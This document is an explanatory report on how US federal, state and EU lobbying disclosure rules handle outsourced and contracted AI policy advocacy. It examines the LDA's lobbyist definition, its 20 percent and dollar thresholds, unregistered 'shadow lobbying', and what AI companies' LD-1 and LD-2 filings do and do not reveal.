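# Do lobbying disclosure rules capture outsourced and contracted AI policy advocacy?

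## How AI policy advocacy is outsourced and what disclosure is meant to reveal

Lobbying disclosure laws require people who are paid to influence government to publicly report some facts about that work, but they largely leave the lobbying itself unrestricted. They are meant to let officials, reporters and voters look up who is behind an argument about a bill or regulation. They do this most easily when the person making the argument is employed by the company that wants the result.

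Much advocacy on artificial intelligence goes through intermediaries, and lobbying reports may not name everyone involved. Suppose an AI company opposes a bill in Congress. Its registered lobbyist visits Senate staff, and a quarterly public report names the lobbyist, the company and the subject. The company also belongs to a trade association, which pays a self-employed contractor to draft amendments to the same bill. The association's lobbyist gives those amendments to the same staff. The report on this second effort names the association and its lobbyist, but it need not name the contractor who wrote the amendments. It also need not name the company, unless the company plays a large enough part in funding and directing the association's lobbying.

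### Who speaks, for whom, and who pays

A disclosure law can reveal who speaks to officials, on whose behalf, and who pays for the work. When a company sends its own employee, one entry on a form covers all three. If it hires someone outside the company, these become separate facts, and a filing can report one accurately without revealing the others.

A lobbyist's name does not identify the client, because lobbyists often have several. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, searched filings at the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 people who reported lobbying on these subjects at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client gave 6,110, or roughly 1.7 clients per lobbyist on these subjects alone.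 Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation and blames the lobbyists for the lack of it, but the counts rest on official filings. They are probably low, because the search would miss a filing that concerned data centers but mentioned only "energy infrastructure".

Disclosure can close this first gap. In March 2026 the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman welcomed the White House's proposals for AI legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) identified some of his clients from lobbying disclosures, including the Technology CEO Council and a16z Capital Management, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Readers could then take those clients into account when judging his praise.

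The council, however, is a membership body, and readers cannot tell from its name which members paid for a given piece of lobbying, or how much. The same is true of the Data Center Coalition. Tanglis and O'Grady list OpenAI and Anthropic among its members and report that it hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centers in 2025. Readers can tell from the coalition's name that it represents the data center industry, but not whether OpenAI in particular asked for a position or even agreed with it.

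Disclosure can also show how much a company spent on lobbying without naming everyone who did the work. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. Such a total can include the cost of research and drafting by people the company does not have to name.

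Some advocacy also escapes lobbying records because of where it happens. GQS, the consulting firm of former Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chairman Rich Glick, represents the Data Center Coalition in the stakeholder process of PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The commission has authority over PJM's rules, which affect what data centers pay for power and how soon they get it. But PJM is a grid operator, not a government agency, and although the arrangement isn't secret, Tanglis and O'Grady cite GQS's work there as influence that lobbying data will miss.

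### The ways to buy advocacy

Organizations can try to shape AI policy through about eight common arrangements, and large organizations use several at once. Critics of the AI industry also use most of these arrangements.

In-house staff are employees who follow legislation, write position papers and meet officials on their employer's behalf. Executives do this work as well. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. An official in such a meeting knows whom the visitor represents, but whether the public record names the visitor depends on how the law defines a lobbyist.

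A lobbying firm such as Mehlman Consulting sells access, advice and meetings to many clients and reports on each client separately. Monument Advocacy represents the driverless-car company Waymo, and Invariant represents Apple, according to Bloomberg Government. Law firms such as DLA Piper, which has a head of AI policy, compete for the same business.

A public affairs consultancy plans campaigns. It may commission polls, write opinion articles, train spokespeople or recruit allies, all without speaking to officials. These consultancies overlap with lobbying firms, and Invariant, for example, sells both lobbying and communications. A client can therefore buy both services from the same firm, and only the lobbying may lead to a public filing.

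Contractors do policy work for an organization without being its employees. Some are self-employed, and others work for a staffing agency that bills the organization for their time. They may do the same work as the organization's own staff, such as tracking bills or drafting amendments and testimony. Their legal position differs because someone else may be their employer, and because a contractor who never meets officials may not count as a lobbyist.

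A trade association is a standing body that companies in an industry fund through dues. Members share the cost of lobbying, and because the association lobbies in its own name, each member can keep some distance from an unpopular position. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 91 lobbyists working on AI for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2025, more than for any other client, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta.

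An ad hoc coalition brings organizations together around one bill or issue, sometimes for only a few months. It may have a name, a website and a hired spokesperson but no staff of its own, and its members may have little in common outside the campaign. It can be hard to tell a coalition from a trade association. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025, includes Meta, Microsoft and Google alongside ExxonMobil, Duke Energy and Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-chairs are Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, and Garret Graves, a former member of the House. Tanglis and O'Grady class it as a trade group and did not find it in lobbying disclosures by early 2026, possibly only because it was new.

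Nonprofits publish research, testify, organize supporters and in many cases lobby, with money from companies, foundations or individual donors. Examples include Public Citizen and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes many of the AI rules Public Citizen would welcome. One type of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and need not disclose its donors to the public. A company or a wealthy critic of AI companies can therefore fund a 501(c)(4)'s public advocacy without being named.

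A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. It can influence AI policy without lobbying, by running advertisements that help or hurt politicians who will later vote on AI bills. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission under campaign finance law, which is separate from lobbying law. When a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the report lists the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own funders may remain unknown.

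### What the campaigns are about

Four disputes account for most of the campaigns. They run in different places, which matters because each government has its own disclosure rules.

The central question in Washington is preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House sent Congress a legislative framework the following March. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the administration's actions is a statute. A House with a Democratic majority takes up the question in January 2027, and sponsors there are rewriting the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

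Child safety online, particularly with chatbots, is in dispute in both Congress and the states. The House passed a package of online safety bills in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026), and a Senate committee has since advanced four competing proposals that extend to chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). Technology companies are helping to write such bills while seeking exemptions for some of their main products (McQue, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, NPR, 2026). In June, the White House offered to trade federal child safety measures for a block on state AI laws (Stan, *White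 House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026).

Disputes over data centers are largely local and concern electricity, land and public subsidies. By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centers that year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) classes 46 of them as limiting development and one as favoring it.

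In Europe, AI lobbying centers on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In mid-2026, EU legislators amended it and postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the dates given in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Lobbying has since turned to enforcement. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were pressing EU leaders to enforce the law in full. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, itself campaigns for strict AI rules.

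The November 2026 midterm elections may shift more American advocacy to state capitals. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but they also gained six governorships and full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

### Three sets of disclosure rules

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), which Congress passed in 1995 and tightened in 2007, governs lobbying of the US federal government. It covers paid communication with members of Congress, their staff and certain executive-branch officials, along with the preparation for it. Lobbying firms, and organizations with their own lobbyists, must register and then report every quarter to the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who publish the filings. Those two offices cannot prosecute, but they refer suspected violations to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, who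 can seek civil or criminal penalties. In the act's opening findings, Congress cited the public's need to know about the efforts of paid lobbyists, and the act requires registration only when someone counts as a lobbyist, however much money is involved.

State laws cover the lobbying of state governments, and a federal registration does not satisfy them. Each state has its own statute, definitions, forms and regulator. In California, lobbyists file with the Secretary of State, and the Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the rules. In New York, the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government does both. Some states, unlike the LDA, also treat paid appeals to the public as lobbying, so whether an advertisement about an AI bill appears in public records can depend on which government is considering the bill.

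The EU Transparency Register covers efforts to influence the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission. Unlike the LDA, it includes indirect influence, such as public campaigns, as well as meetings. But it rests on a 2021 agreement among the three institutions, and no EU statute requires outside organizations to register. Instead, the institutions make registration a condition of certain privileges, such as meetings with commissioners and passes to Parliament's buildings. A campaigner who needs none of these privileges can legally stay off the register. The institutions' joint secretariat runs the register and can investigate complaints and remove organizations that break the register's code of conduct.

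## Who counts as a lobbyist under US federal law

The LDA requires registration only when someone counts as a lobbyist, so what the public can see depends largely on how the law defines that word. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and who spends at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. The law also exempts lobbying below certain dollar thresholds.

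The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains, with worked examples, how the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the filings, interpret these rules. It lacks the force of law and does not bind the US Attorney who enforces the act.

### Payment and contacts

The client's payment need not be cash. In one of the guidance's examples, a firm takes stock options instead of a fee and must still report them as income. The act does not cover unpaid advocates, so even an AI researcher who regularly visits Congress on her days off to argue for stricter rules is not a lobbyist.

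A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. It can concern federal legislation, a rule, an executive order or any other government policy. It can also concern a nomination before the Senate or the running of a federal program, including the award of a contract or license. A chipmaker's consultant who presses the Secretary of Commerce for an export license is therefore making a lobbying contact.

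Two contacts are enough to meet this part of the test, even if they are calls to two covered officials on the same day about the same bill. If a call drops and the parties resume it later, that may be a single contact, but conversations with the same official on different days normally count separately. The two contacts can fall in different quarters. In one of the guidance's examples, a supervisor tells an employee to contact her congressman about a legislative issue that takes up 25 percent of her time. She does so on June 1 and expects to make no further contacts, so her company does not have to register. In August the supervisor tells her to follow up. That second contact makes her a lobbyist, and the company has 45 days to register. If the company had hired her to make repeated contacts, the 45 days would have started when it hired her.

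### Which officials the act covers

In Congress, the act covers almost everyone a lobbyist would want to meet, including members, elected officers, and the staff of members, committees, leadership offices and caucuses. In the executive branch, it covers far fewer people. They include the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, officials on the five levels of the Executive Schedule (the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees), and military officers of one-star rank or higher. They also include Schedule C employees, whom agencies appoint to confidential or policy-making jobs, mostly at grade 15 of the civil service pay scale or lower, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Position Descriptions*.

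Most career civil servants are not on the list, and neither are members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers, unless they also hold a listed position. This matters for AI policy because career staff draft many of the rules. A consultant could spend months trying to persuade the career officials who write export controls on AI chips without making a lobbying contact, but raising the same point with the Secretary of Commerce would count as one.

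In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 career officials who work on policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). A memo from OPM's director described their positions as having a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" (Kupor, 2026, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*). The LDA uses nearly the same words for the appointees it covers, which might suggest that all 8,000 are now covered officials.

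Appointees in the new schedule are probably not covered officials under the LDA. For these appointees, the LDA refers to a single clause of the civil service law, *5 USC 7511*, which concerns positions that OPM has taken out of competitive hiring. A separate clause concerns positions that the President has taken out. The Code of Federal Regulations, as amended in February 2026, lets the President place positions directly in the new schedule, and Trump did so by executive order. Until 1998 the LDA cited the whole provision, and that wording would probably have included these officials. The official guidance predates the order and mentions only Schedule C.

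A lobbyist who is unsure whether someone is a covered official can ask, and that person or their office must answer. The law firm Wiley also pointed its clients to a government website that lists presidential appointees by name and title (*OPM's New PLUM Website Facilitates LDA Reporting*).

The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not cover state officials. If a company sends a dozen people to Sacramento to oppose a California AI bill, their meetings with state officials do not count toward the federal test for who is a lobbyist.

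### Communications that do not count

Congress also excluded many kinds of communication with covered officials from the definition of a lobbying contact, including several that are common in AI policy.

Testimony to a congressional committee is not a lobbying contact, nor is a statement submitted for the hearing record. Comments in reply to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, are also excluded if they go to the official named in the notice. An AI company can therefore send an agency a hundred pages of recommendations in a public consultation without making a lobbying contact. The law also excludes speeches, articles, published reports, anything in the mass media (including advertising), and participation in a formal federal advisory committee.

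These exceptions keep fairly little from the public, because most of this material is published anyway under its author's name, though the author's funders may not be disclosed. More can stay hidden under the exception for written answers to a covered official's request for specific information. If a Senate aide asks an AI developer how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, the developer can reply by email without making a lobbying contact, and the email may never become public. The exception does not cover a reply by telephone, and it probably does not cover unrequested advice, such as a suggested amendment at the end of the email.

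The exceptions also cover asking for a meeting or the status of a bill, provided the person isn't trying to influence the official. Whether the exception applies can depend on who is asking. The guidance describes a former congressional chief of staff who now works for a law firm with a lobbying client and calls her old boss to ask about legislation that affects the client. Even if she raises only routine matters, the client presumably expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member.

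Time spent on an excepted communication can still count toward the 20 percent test. If an adviser drafts testimony that the client also uses in meetings with Senate staff, the drafting supports lobbying contacts, and the adviser must count those hours as lobbying activities.

### Twenty percent of the time worked for one client

Lobbying activities include lobbying contacts, research and planning done for use in them, and coordination with other people's lobbying. Whether work counts depends on its purpose when it is done. Tracking an AI bill counts if the client is thinking of approaching officials about it. A report to the client on a finished campaign probably doesn't count unless the client will use it to plan the next one.

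The 20 percent is a share of the time the person works for that client. The Monkey Cage's *Shadow Lobbyists and the Revolving Door* (2013) compared the threshold to a full day every week for three months. That is right for a full-time employee, but a consultant who works ten hours for a client in that period reaches 20 percent after two hours of lobbying. Before 2007 the period was six months, which made it easier to offset a few busy weeks of lobbying with quieter ones.

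Under this test, most chief executives do not count as lobbyists. Jensen Huang spent months lobbying for permission to sell Nvidia's chips in China, but he would count as a lobbyist under the LDA only if lobbying activities took up at least a fifth of his working time for Nvidia over a three-month period. The guidance describes a similar case in which a defense contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The contractor does not list him as a lobbyist, but because it is registered, it must include his plane ticket and part of his salary in its lobbying expenses.

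Each person must meet the whole test individually. In another of the guidance's examples, two lawyers at the same firm work for one client. Lawyer A spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying activities and contacts officials. Lawyer B spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying activities but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, because Lawyer A spends too little time on lobbying activities and Lawyer B makes no contacts. The firm therefore need not register for that client, whatever it earns from the work. If the two work equal hours, lobbying takes up exactly 20 percent of their combined time, so one lawyer doing all of this work would be a lobbyist.

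### The money thresholds

Once someone meets the definition of a lobbyist, whether anyone must register depends on the amount of money involved. A lobbying firm, which under the act includes a self-employed lobbyist, need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying activities in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists is exempt if its total lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less in a quarter. Both exemptions end as soon as the firm or organization expects to exceed the limit. These limits have applied since January 2025. The statute requires its base amounts of $2,500 and $10,000 to be adjusted for inflation every four years, so the next adjustment is due in January 2029.

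The totals include work by people who are not lobbyists. If a trade association spends $8,500 in a quarter on the lobbying activities of an employee who is a lobbyist and another $8,500 on a colleague who only prepares his materials, it must register because the total is $17,000. It would also have to register if it spent $10,000 on its staff's lobbying and $7,000 on an outside firm.

These are small sums by Washington standards. At $500 an hour, a consultant reaches the $3,500 limit after seven hours.

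### The strategic adviser

Some people, often former officials, sell advice on how to influence government but leave most or all contact with officials to others. They commonly call themselves strategic or policy advisers. The best known is Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader who advised clients at the firms Alston & Bird and DLA Piper without registering as a lobbyist. Critics named this gap in the law the "Daschle loophole." *What is shadow lobbying?* (Sunlight Foundation, 2016) reports that he registered in March 2016.

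AI companies use such advisers too. The Nation's 2014 investigation *Where Have All the Lobbyists Gone?* found no entry in the registration database for Zach Wamp, a former congressman who worked for the data-analysis company Palantir. Palantir's lawyer would not comment on what Wamp did for the company. Wamp's absence from the database does not mean he broke the law, because advice alone does not require registration.

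A made-up example shows how close an adviser can come to counting as a lobbyist. An AI developer hires a former Senate committee director, now self-employed, for $500 an hour. Over three months she works 120 hours. She spends 100 of them on work unrelated to approaching officials, such as forecasting regulation for the product team and coaching executives for press interviews. She spends another 18 drafting amendments and talking points for the developer's own lobbyists to take to the Senate, and the last two on two calls urging former colleagues on the committee's staff to change an AI bill.

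All 20 hours of drafting and calling are lobbying activities, but they make up 16.7 percent of the 120 hours. She is therefore not a lobbyist, although the developer has paid her $10,000 for lobbying activities, almost three times the threshold for a firm. If the developer is registered, it must include the $10,000 in its quarterly total but does not have to name her.

Now suppose the developer cancels 30 hours of the press coaching and nothing else changes. She works 90 hours, and the same 20 hours are now 22.2 percent of the total. That makes her a lobbyist, and because her lobbying income is over $3,500, she must register, even though the committee staff have heard the same things from her in both cases.

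She could still avoid registration by asking one of the developer's own lobbyists to make one of the two calls. She would then have made only one lobbying contact, so she would not be a lobbyist even if she spent all 90 hours on the bill.

### Corporate policy staff

Companies also employ many people who study and plan policy work but are not lobbyists under the LDA. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) tried to count them using public LinkedIn profiles of roughly 100 million workers, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. They looked for job titles with terms such as "policy" or "public affairs." Because titles can mislead (a "government contract manager," for example, does not usually work on policy), they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, read more than 40,000 job postings and decide which ones described policy jobs. They checked 500 of these by hand and agreed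 with the model on 95.8 percent. They then used the results to train a statistical model that estimates how likely each worker was to hold a policy job, based on title, industry, company size and year.

The companies studied had an estimated total of about 259,000 policy workers in the United States, or 167,417 without staff who only handle regulatory compliance. Their disclosure filings named 12,923 lobbyists. Policy teams were therefore very roughly 13 times the size of lobbying teams, or 20 times if compliance staff are included.

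The average company had about 1.5 policy workers and 0.68 lobbyists, a ratio of a little over two. The average Fortune 100 company had about 52 policy workers and 18 lobbyists, a ratio of a little under three. Meta had 126 policy workers and 64 lobbyists.

Hall and Sun do not explain the gap, but the two calculations appear to count people differently. A lobbyist at an outside firm who represents five of the companies probably appears once in the total and five times in the averages, which makes lobbying teams look larger in the averages. Staff turnover may matter even more. Roughly 10,000 companies with an average of 1.5 policy workers each would have only about 15,000 at any one time, so the total of 167,417 may include everyone who held such a job during the study period, which began in 2010. For a typical company at a given moment, two or three policy workers per lobbyist is the better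 estimate.

The study notes that its data do not show what policy staff do each day or how much of their time goes to politics, so headcounts cannot be used to compare effort. It also notes that the true number of policy staff is higher if they are unusually likely to avoid LinkedIn.

Treating these employees as unregistered lobbyists would also be a mistake. When Hall and Sun sorted policy job postings by main function, 42 percent were for regulatory compliance and only about 16 percent for advocacy with policymakers. Some of that advocacy is aimed at officials the LDA doesn't cover. The gaming company Roblox, for example, wanted a policy manager to build relationships with state policymakers. Some policy staff are already registered, including about a quarter of the in-house lobbyists in Hall and Sun's sample.

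### Estimates of unregistered lobbying

The number of registered federal lobbyists fell from 14,829 in 2007 to 11,504 in 2015, according to the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group. Reported spending on lobbying fell much less, from $3.5 billion in 2009 to $3.21 billion in 2015. Researchers quoted in Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) concluded that much of the apparent decline in lobbying was not real, because former lobbyists had kept their jobs and still influenced policy as "policy advisors" or under similar titles.

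*How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (LaPira 2013) tries to estimate how many people work in policy advocacy without registering as lobbyists. LaPira and Herschel Thomas, both political scientists, drew a random sample from Lobbyist.info, a commercial directory of people who work in policy advocacy, and had students research each person's career. They found that 52.3 percent of the sample, give or take 5.1 points, had reported no lobbying in 2012. That would mean about one unregistered advocate for every registered lobbyist. It does not mean that half of Washington's lobbyists were breaking the law, because the directory also lists people who may never contact an official. LaPira's estimate that lobbying cost $6.7 billion that year is weaker, since he assumed that an unregistered advocate costs as much as a registered one, about $270,000 a year.

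LaPira also found that former executive-branch employees were less likely to report lobbying than former congressional staff. The narrow list of covered executive officials may be part of the reason. An adviser who deals with career staff at their former agency may have no lobbying contacts to report.

In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023) followed former congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when it hired one of them, about as much as when it hired a registered lobbyist of median skill. d'Este and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with these staff spending less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying. They estimate that unregistered staff contributed $149 million in revenue, concentrated in the largest firms.

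Revenue is an indirect measure of time, however. A former chief of staff may attract clients with a well-known name, or save registered colleagues weeks of work with an hour's advice. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp*, the same economists accept that large firms may give such people enough support from registered lobbyists to stay legitimately under the threshold. Large firms may also be good places to hide more extensive lobbying, and the revenue figures don't show which is happening. The data also exclude organizations without a lobbying practice, such as think tanks, where Draca (2023) suspects there may be many more unregistered former staff.

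None of these researchers measured AI lobbying separately. Public Citizen found 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI in 2025. If LaPira's ratio applied to AI today, there would be about as many unregistered advocates, but his sample is from 2012 and covers every subject. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits a sample of lobbyists' reports for Congress every year, but these audits miss people who never register, because they file no reports.

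### Whether the 20 percent rule only spares occasional advocates

The main defense of the 20 percent rule is that it exempts occasional advocates. The law counts contacts over the whole time a person works for a client, so without the rule an AI company's engineer who briefed Senate staff twice in five years would be a lobbyist. The money threshold would not exempt her, because the large AI companies spend far more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Her employer would have to list her by name, and she would have to report her political contributions twice a year. Many engineers would probably decline to brief staff, and Congress would lose technical advice it needs. The same applies to a safety researcher at a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules.

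The defense is a good one for employees like these, but much weaker for people whom clients hire for their political knowledge and connections, because the rule measures the share of a person's work spent on lobbying and ignores the total amount. The law professor William Luneburg, quoted in The Monkey Cage, said someone can do "a hell of a lot of lobbying" with 19 percent of their time. A consultant who works full time for one client puts in about 520 hours in three months and can spend 98 of them on lobbying activities, including any number of calls to senators, without becoming a lobbyist. Another consultant who works 40 hours for a client, and spends eight of them lobbying at $500 an hour, has to register.

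The former lobbyists who kept their jobs under new titles were hardly occasional advocates either. LaPira, who supported a bill to close this loophole, said people avoid registering for reasons unrelated to how much they lobby, including the stigma of the word "lobbyist" and the Obama administration's limits on hiring lobbyists.

Outsiders also cannot check whether someone meets the 20 percent threshold. The LDA has no special record-keeping rules, and an adviser who concludes that lobbying took up 17 percent of her time does not have to show anyone how she calculated it.

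## What a registered consultant's filing shows, and who checks it

The LDA works best when a company openly hires a lobbying firm whose staff clearly meet the test for registration. The firm must then name its client and its lobbyists on a public form and report its fees every quarter. The forms give much less detail about what the lobbyists did.

### The registration form

In late 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, hired two Washington lobbying firms, and each registered on form LD-1. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* is the shorter of the two filings. The firm listed December 17, 2025 as its effective date of registration and signed the form 30 days later, within the 45 days the law allows.

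The firm first enters its own name and the client's on the form. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid named Anthropic and described its business as "Artificial Intelligence". Miller Strategies, registering for OpenAI, entered a goal in the same field: "Build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) to ensure it benefits everyone." A firm files a separate registration for each client. A lobbyist who speaks to a covered official must, on request, name the client and say whether she is registered.

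The form then lists the lobbyists and any covered government jobs they held in the 20 years before they first lobbied for the client. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid named four people, including a former chief of staff to two Republican members of the House and a former legislative director to two Republican senators. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic, which took effect on November 1, lists six lobbyists. All six had held covered jobs, and one worked in the White House during President Trump's first term. These two forms alone show that Anthropic was paying for Republican connections when Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House.

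The firm must also choose one or more codes for the general subject. There is no code for AI, so Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid chose "SCI", for science and technology, while Fierce chose the codes for the computer industry and energy. Anyone looking for AI lobbying has to search the next field, where firms describe the specific issues in their own words. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid wrote only "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence." Fierce gave more detail, mentioning the administration's AI Action Plan, export controls and permits for energy projects. Both firms were describing work for the same client, about six weeks apart.

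The remaining fields cover other organizations that help fund and direct the lobbying, foreign owners and backers, and lobbyists' convictions for crimes such as bribery and fraud. Neither firm named any outside organization. An LD-1 has no field for the fee, which first appears in the quarterly report.

### The quarterly report

A registrant must file Form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic (2026) filed its own report for the first quarter of 2026 on April 20, the last day allowed. If one of its lobbyists called a senator's office on January 2, the public had no record of that work for more than three months.

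Lobbying firms and companies use the same form, but a firm reports its income from the client, while a company with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. Anthropic reported $1,560,000. Filers round to the nearest $10,000, and below $5,000 they only tick a box. These rules hardly matter for a sum like Anthropic's, but they do for a small consultancy. A firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000, and so does one that earned $14,000.

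The rest of the form is arranged by issue code. Under each code the registrant lists the specific issues, the parts of government its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on that subject. Readers often can't tell which lobbyist handled which issue, because the same names appear under every code. Anthropic listed the same seven employees under all three of its codes (computer industry, science and defense). A *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, which covers "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", repeats the names of its seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress, under each of four codes.

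Anthropic's list of specific issues has about 16 items under the computer industry code, including export controls, energy infrastructure, a package of bills on children's online safety, AI in health care, and the Census Bureau's budget.

Anthropic listed the House, the Senate and the White House Office as the bodies its lobbyists had contacted. It did not list the Commerce Department or the Pentagon, although the issues it reported included Commerce's rule on AI chip exports and the Pentagon's purchasing and its policy on acceptable uses of AI. Anthropic's lobbyists may have raised these matters only with Congress and the White House, or they may have spoken to career staff at the departments, who mostly aren't covered officials. Executives may also have done the talking, since the field covers only contacts by lobbyists. A reader can't tell which explanation is right. In the second quarter,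 the company's lobbyists did meet Commerce officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

### What the forms leave out

The most obvious omission from an LD-2 is which officials the firm met. The LDA does not require firms to report officials' names, meeting dates or the number of meetings, so a firm that writes "House of Representatives" may have met the Speaker or one junior aide, once or 50 times. The filing therefore does not show whether a lobbyist saw the sponsor of an AI bill the week before an amendment appeared.

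The forms also have no field for the client's position. Anthropic and the registrant that lobbied on superintelligence both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on export controls. Neither had to state whether it wanted the bill to pass, and a chipmaker that opposed it could describe its work in the same words.

Sometimes a filer's wording reveals the position. The federal budget section of the same report on superintelligence mentions "codifying and funding" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. A registrant that wanted to abolish the office would probably have worded this differently. But the LDA does not require such hints, and most of that report is bill titles and numbers.

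The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House expect filers to be specific. Under their guidance, filers must give more than a bill number, because many bills are long and a client may care about only one provision. A member of the public should be able to understand the client's issue from the report alone. Filers don't always meet that standard. On OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, the whole entry under the computer industry code is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright." The entry shows that OpenAI lobbied about copyright, but not which law or rule it wanted to change or keep.

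Disclosures for critics of the AI industry can be just as vague. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that wanted federal safety rules for advanced AI, also hired outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists the registered subject as "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology", which could also describe the work of Microsoft or Nvidia. The lobbyists reported contacts with the House in two quarters and then ended the engagement.

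The disclosures for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, are clearer. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI*, its hired lobbyists named three House bills, two on deepfakes and one on AI fraud. Readers could look up each bill, but the list doesn't show whether ControlAI supported them or what its larger aim is.

Third, a filing doesn't show how much of a firm's fee was for AI. A firm reports one sum per client per quarter, however many subjects it worked on. In late 2024, for example, West Front Strategies reported $60,000 from Microsoft for lobbying on AI and other issues. AI might have accounted for nearly all of that work or very little of it. Even when all the work is on technology policy, a single sum can cover AI and other subjects. Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* (2026) reproduces a firm's report of $50,000 for work on cybersecurity,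 deepfakes, misinformation and AI policy, all under the code for telecommunications.

A fee also doesn't reliably show how much lobbying took place. In one example from the official guidance, a lobbyist works nearly full time for a client from January to March, then makes one lobbying contact in the next quarter, when the fees are $10,000. The firm must still report the $10,000. This rule helps disclosure because a registered firm can't drop out of the records whenever work is slow. But a reader who sees $10,000 for the second quarter can't tell that it paid for one contact.

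### Counting the same money twice

When a company has its own lobbyists and also hires outside firms, the firms report their fees as income and the company must include those fees in its own expenses, so the same dollars appear in two sets of filings.

According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, OpenAI reported spending $1.02 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Four outside firms also reported income from OpenAI: $150,000 for Miller Strategies, $80,000 for Akin Gump, and $50,000 each for DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs. OpenAI's total already includes this $330,000, so adding the firms' reports to it would count that money twice and give $1.35 million. The other $690,000 went on OpenAI's own staff and other costs, give or take about $25,000 because all five reports are rounded.

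A client without lobbyists of its own files no report, so the outside firms' filings are the only federal lobbying record of its spending. To work out what one organization spent, a reader should use its own total if it files one and otherwise add up the firms' reports.

Trade association dues cause the same problem. A company that files its own reports must ask each association it belongs to how much of the company's dues pays for lobbying, and include that amount in its expenses. The association reports the same lobbying as its own. Adding Microsoft's total to that of a trade group it belongs to therefore counts some of the money twice.

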